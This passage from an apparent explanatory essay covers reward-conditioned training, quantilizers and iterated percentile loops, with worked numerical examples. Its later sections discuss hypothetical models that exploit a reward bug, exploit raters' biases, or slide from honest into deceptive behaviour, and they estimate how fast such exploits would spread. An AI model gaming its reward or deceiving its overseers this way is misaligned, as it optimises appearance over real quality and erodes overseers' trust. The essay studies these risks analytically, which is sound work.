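A model that continues the straight line would produce x around 6.4 when asked for a reward of 8. This predicts the judge's score very well, because the judge would give these examples about 6.4 on average and occasionally an 8, but their average true reward is 1.6. A model that stayed level at 2.88 would predict scores less well but earn a higher true reward.

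In the earlier version of the turning reward, the judge's scores turned around too, so one new score at x = 6.4 exposed the error. Here a new score from the same judge would be about 6.4, which would seem to show that the model was right. Collecting more attempts, scoring them and retraining would therefore reinforce the mistake.

More labelled data may also make the model less likely to learn true quality. If the dataset contains examples where appearance and quality differ, their labels follow appearance, because the judge responded to appearance. A model that predicts the judge's reaction, including the judge's mistakes, then gets a higher likelihood than one that predicts true quality. An inductive bias towards simple functions might favour true quality in some cases, but the likelihood gives no reason to expect this.

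### What evidence could tell them apart

Repeating a measurement can expose some of these problems. Running the same actions again shows how much of a high return was luck, and asking several judges to score the same example shows how much of its score was random error. But if all the judges overlook the same fault, averaging their scores won't correct for it.

To separate quality from appearance, the developer needs a measurement that doesn't depend on the judge's impression. For a program, this could be a set of tests the judge never saw, and for medical advice, whether patients recovered. An expert with much more time, or with access to an essay's sources, might also notice what the original judge missed.

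A developer who can make this careful measurement only a few times should make it on outputs generated for high targets. Auditing a single output generated for a target of 8 would probably be enough to tell which account is right, since the two accounts predict true rewards of about 6.4 and 1.6. An audit of 100 random data points from the running example would almost certainly find that quality and appearance agree, because x so rarely exceeds 4.

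When nobody can measure quality reliably at that level, the developer can still test the judge by altering examples whose quality is known. Inserting a subtle error into a correct proof lowers its quality but may not change how good it looks. Rewriting a weak argument in more confident language makes it look better without improving it. If the judge's score doesn't fall for the altered proof, or rises for the rewritten argument, the labels follow appearance rather than quality in at least that case. A judge who passes both tests may still overlook faults that only occur in much better-looking work.

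## Can a model improve on its data without being asked for unseen rewards?

A developer can ask only for rewards that the data contain and still get outputs better than the average example. If the developer then scores those outputs and retrains on them, the range of recorded rewards moves up. None of the 1,000 original pairs in the running example has a recorded reward of 4, but such pairs may be common among a later model's outputs.

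### Targets that the data contain

The simplest choice is a fixed target that many recorded examples reached, such as 2 in the running example. But choosing a good one takes some knowledge of the task. According to Rawat, unless the environment is nearly deterministic, the Decision Transformer finds the best policy only when the target matches what that policy would earn.

Requesting a percentile of the recorded rewards does not require that knowledge. In the running example, the 95th percentile is 1.84, and requesting it gives an average true reward of 1.47.

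This is close to a quantilizer, an idea from AI safety. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as what people normally do, and picks at random from the top fraction q of it, as ranked by an objective. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it for objectives that leave out something people care about. The abstract of her paper, in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that makes money on the stock market regardless of whether it causes a crash.

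Quantilizing, like conditioning on any event of probability q, makes no option more than 1/q times as likely as before. So for any non-negative measure of harm, the average harm is at most 1/q times the average under the base distribution. If q is 0.05 and normal behaviour causes a disaster once in a million attempts, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 50,000 attempts. This bound holds even if nobody knows in advance what the disaster would be.

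A model trained on the label "in the top 5%" would act as a quantilizer if it learned the distribution exactly. Conditioning on exactly 1.84 instead selects examples at the lower edge of the top 5%. Their average true reward is 1.47, compared with about 1.8 for the whole top 5%. The 1/q bound doesn't automatically cover conditioning on a single value, but doing so also leaves out the most extreme scores, which are the most likely to come from luck or error.

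### Sampling the target from the model's own predictions

Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, trained one network on recorded play from 41 Atari games and used its own predictions to set the target. They put the return after the game image in the sequence, so the network learns to predict which returns usually follow a given situation. At each step, the software multiplies the predicted probability of each return R by

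exp(κ × (R − R_low) / (R_high − R_low)),

with κ set to 10, and draws a target from the result. The network then generates an action for that target.

Their returns ran from −20 to 100, so the formula multiplies the odds of a return of 60 over a return of 0 by e⁵, or about 148. Suppose the network gives a 90% probability to a return of 0 and a 10% probability to a return of 60. After tilting, the software picks 60 about 94% of the time. If the network had given 60 a probability of only one in 100,000, the software would pick it about 0.15% of the time. The targets are therefore high but plausible if the predicted probabilities are accurate. The largest possible factor is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, so if the network overestimates the probability of a very high return, the software could still pick a target that is absent from the data.

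The model beat the same kind of network trained without returns in 31 of the 41 games. Averaged over the middle half of the games, it scored 126% of human level, compared with 101% for its training data. In several games, its three best runs scored well above the best run in its training data. Lee and colleagues trained each model only once, but their comparison with the network trained without returns covers far more games than Chen and colleagues' did. It suggests that a plausible target improves play.

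Tilting, a form of KL-penalised optimisation, is more aggressive than a percentile because it can strongly favour an outcome that is rare in the data if that outcome's reward is high enough.

### Acting, recording the results and retraining

In 2022 the AI safety researcher Sam Marks proposed using a percentile target in a loop. A developer first trains a model on people's attempts at a task. The model then acts with a target such as the 95th percentile of the recorded rewards. The software records the rewards it earns, and the developer retrains it on the new episodes. The target rises as the recorded rewards rise.

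The table shows three rounds of this in the running example. In each round, the developer sets the target at the 95th percentile of the latest recorded rewards, generates new examples, has the judge score them, and refits the model to the new examples alone. The figures are for a model that fits its training data exactly.

| Round | Target reward | Mean true reward | Variance of x |
|---|---|---|---|
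| Original data | – | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.84 | 1.47 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 2.57 | 1.96 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 2.95 | 2.27 | 0.08 |

The mean rises by 1.47 in round 1, 0.49 in round 2 and 0.30 in round 3. The gains shrink because each round leaves less variation to select from. The outputs of round 1 vary much less than the original data, but the judge is as noisy as before, so by round 3 most of the difference between a high-scoring example and an average one is noise. An extra point of recorded reward corresponds to 0.8 points of true reward in round 1, 0.44 in round 2 and 0.31 in round 3.

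Three rounds achieve nothing here that a single request couldn't, since asking the original model for 2.95 gives an average of 2.36. The loop becomes useful later. In round 7 the target is 3.69, higher than any reward in the original 1,000 pairs, but about 50 of the latest 1,000 examples reach it, so the developer is asking for a reward that the latest data contains. Progress is very slow, though. After n rounds the variance is 1/(1 + 4n), and the mean takes about 500 rounds to reach 6.4.

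If the developer had instead kept asking for 2, the mean would have risen from 1.6 to 1.78 to 1.85 and eventually levelled off at 2. Repeating a fixed request gradually removes the shortfall due to luck, but then improvement stops.

### Why the loop needs variation

In *Online Decision Transformer*, Zheng, Zhang and Grover (2022) built a loop of this kind for simulated robots. They trained a model on recorded episodes and filled a buffer with the best ones. The robot then ran one new episode, and the software relabelled it with the return it actually earned and put it in the buffer in place of the oldest. After 300 training updates, the robot ran another episode. When they left out the relabelling, performance soon plateaued at a mediocre level.

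Zheng and colleagues' policy outputs a bell curve for each action. Maximum-likelihood training narrows the curve to fit the recorded actions, which in the loop increasingly come from the policy itself. A narrow policy produces narrow data, and training on those data keeps it narrow. They therefore minimise the usual loss while keeping the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is, above a minimum. The minimum applies to the average over 20 steps, so the policy can still act precisely at some steps if it explores more at others. For an action that is a single number, the minimum corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.09.

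In the running example, suppose the developer widens the spread of the model's outputs after each round so that their variance never falls below 0.2. The mean true reward then rises by 0.49 in every round after the first and reaches 6.4 in 11 rounds instead of 500.

In the robot experiments, a version without randomness in its actions became unstable and got worse with more training, while the random version stayed stable. This shows that randomness matters but doesn't isolate the effect of the entropy minimum. In one reported run, the entropy stayed above the minimum without help. Marks suggested that a model's ordinary errors in imitating its data might supply enough exploration.

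After 200,000 steps of practice, the average score on eight robot datasets had risen from 69.4 to 75.6. One dataset for the hopping robot accounted for more than half of the total gain, and HalfCheetah hardly changed. The hopping robot also responded to a narrower range of targets. Before practice, its return rose with the target until the target reached about 0.85 on the paper's scale. Afterwards, the return stopped rising at a target of about 0.1, so nearly every request produced the same behaviour.

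These experiments only partially test Marks's proposal, because Zheng and colleagues set the exploration target at twice an expert's return. On the hopping robot, they also tried setting the target at percentiles of the returns in the buffer. These targets did worse than the fixed one, and higher percentiles did better than lower ones. However, the runs with low percentiles also collected less data, because a hopping robot with a low return falls over sooner. Asking for exactly an expert's return worked nearly as well as asking for double (95.7 compared with 97.5 on one dataset). An unseen target seems to have been mostly harmless here because the model's response stopped changing once the target passed a certain point, and because each new episode received a correct label.

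### Why the feedback has to be real

The researcher Tomek Korbak asked in a comment whether Marks's loop needs access to the real environment. If a model imagines whole episodes, rewards included, and then trains on them, he pointed out, one should expect no change on average. The gradient of the log-likelihood, averaged over the model's own samples, is

the sum over x of q(x) × [∇q(x) / q(x)] = the sum over x of ∇q(x) = ∇1 = 0.

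The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no gradient. Individual batches still move the model a little, but in random directions.

Training only on the imagined episodes with high imagined rewards would change the model, but it wouldn't add information. If the true reward stops rising and starts to fall, a model that has learned a straight line will keep predicting a high reward for x = 6.4 however often the developer retrains it this way, and only a real measurement would correct it. Marks agreed that the environment has to supply the observations and rewards.

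Several recent robot systems use real practice in this way. *Act2Goal* (2025) uses a policy that takes a goal as input, and relabels each attempt with the goal it actually reached. Success on an unfamiliar plug-insertion task rose from 30% to 90%. In simulation, performance improved for three rounds before levelling off, and training on failed attempts alone also helped. *ReGuide* (2026) steers a policy with a learned model of the environment and keeps only the successful attempts. One version mixes them with earlier data in a fixed ratio to preserve existing skills. *Learning from Failure* (2026) also uses failed attempts. It replaces the actions that caused the failures with ones that score better under learned models, then retrains a policy that takes an estimate of advantage as input.

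As the robot improves, a label such as "success" still appears in its training data, but good and barely adequate successes get the same label.

Other researchers have moved away from purely conditional training during practice. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (2024) adds updates that directly increase the reward, and *Online Finetuning Decision Transformers with Pure RL Gradients* (2026) uses only such updates. The 2026 paper identifies relabelling as an obstacle. Its algorithm compares an action's probability before and after an update, presumably under the same request, but relabelling changes the request after the robot has acted. The paper reports better results than earlier online Decision Transformers, so the conditional loop is probably not the fastest way to improve a policy.

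*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that in a nearly deterministic environment, the policies the loop produces stay close to those for the deterministic case, both after a finite number of rounds and in the long run.

### The case that this is safer

Marks was interested in the loop mainly for safety. A model that imitates people learns before it acts, so it can learn that vases break without breaking any. The recordings also reflect preferences that the reward leaves out. If people never knock over a vase while doing a task, a model that imitates their best attempts probably won't either, even if the reward ignores vases. For the same reason, it is less likely to invent a way of cheating.

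The online rounds weaken these advantages because they are meant to produce behaviour that people didn't demonstrate. Marks warned that after enough rounds, the model might treat broken vases or deception as both normal and highly rewarded. He suggested adding human feedback, or always drawing a fixed share of the training data, such as half, from the original human attempts.

Keeping half of the original data slows the loop but doesn't stop it. In round 2 of the running example, doing so lowers the mean only from 1.96 to 1.89. As the new outputs improve, hardly any of the original examples have rewards near the target, so they have little influence on what the model does when asked for that target.

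The quantilizer's guarantee also weakens with repetition. Each round of selecting the top 5% can make an outcome 20 times as likely, so three rounds can make it 8,000 times as likely. The probability of the one-in-a-million disaster could then be as high as one in 125.

Marks described his reasoning as tentative and listed other gaps. The method requires a task that people can demonstrate safely, which may be possible for writing economics papers but is doubtful for running a power grid. Honest and deceptive behaviour might also differ so little that a model could slip from one to the other. In the comments, the writer gwern raised a familiar weakness of imitation. People avoid going near the vase, so the recordings don't cover what to do there, and a robot that drifts too close may behave wildly. Marks agreed that this remains a problem, since the robot can end up in a situation missing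 from the data even when its target is in the data.

### How fast a bad behaviour would spread

Marks expected new behaviours to become common slowly, which would give people time to intervene. gwern disagreed, arguing that a capable model could change its behaviour at once. If scores had followed a bell curve with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, and one episode then exploited a bug to score 10,000, the model would conclude that it had been wrong about the distribution and that the true 95th percentile was probably much nearer 10,000. Larger models also need less experience, and one might learn about the bug from text without ever having exploited it.

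Marks replied that the software calculates the percentile from stored episodes, so the model's estimate of the distribution doesn't affect it. The model also learns to act like past episodes with the requested reward, not to make that reward as likely as possible. With 10,000 stored episodes, 500 are in the top 5%, and only one of those exploits the bug. A model that always exploited it when asked for the top 5% would predict the actions in the other 499 badly.

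Marks seems right about what the training loss favours, but the delay may be short. An exact imitator would exploit the bug in 0.2% of its attempts, or 20 of the next 10,000. All 20 would be in the new top 5% and make up 4% of it. The next round would contain 400 such episodes, or 80% of the top 5%, and in the round after that they would fill it. People would have two rounds in which the behaviour was visible but still rare. Requesting the exact 95th percentile, about 125, would avoid this bug, because episodes that exploit it score 10,000 and so have a different label, but it wouldn't exclude a bug that scores 125.

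This calculation assumes that the model fits its data closely and doesn't generalise from the one episode in some other way. Maximum-likelihood training supports that assumption only for requests and situations that the data cover well, not for the unfamiliar situations gwern had in mind. Gwern's complaint that "probably" is a weak safety property is fair.

### Moderate targets and extreme ones

The researcher Charlie Steiner made a similar case for language models. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to get the highest score it can, even by exploiting its raters' biases. Steiner argued that conditioning on a high score that people still regularly get should exploit those biases less. He also expected it to preserve more variety, which helps someone choosing among several answers. A commenter doubted that it would preserve variety, because OpenAI's text-davinci-002,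 which learned by imitating highly rated samples, had also lost much of its variety. That model took no score as input, but the same narrowing occurs in the running example.

Steiner thought conditioning would still exploit the raters to some extent, and more so as the requested score became more extreme. He had the same concern about Marks's loop, which reaches extreme scores by small steps. In his view, the problem is the policies that get the highest scores, whichever method finds them.

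The running example supports him. The judge scores how good an example appears, while the true reward falls after x = 4. With the variance kept at 0.2 so that the loop makes steady progress, the average true reward peaks at about 3.6 in round 6. The judge's scores keep rising, and by round 11 they average 6.4 while the true reward has fallen to about 1.6. A single request for 8 would have led a straight-line model to the same place, yet every request in the loop was for a reward that about one in 20 of the latest examples had reached or exceeded. The loop does give the developer ten intermediate models to inspect. If the developer can measure the true reward without relying on the judge, careful checks of a few dozen examples per round would show it falling behind the judge's scores by round 7 or 8.
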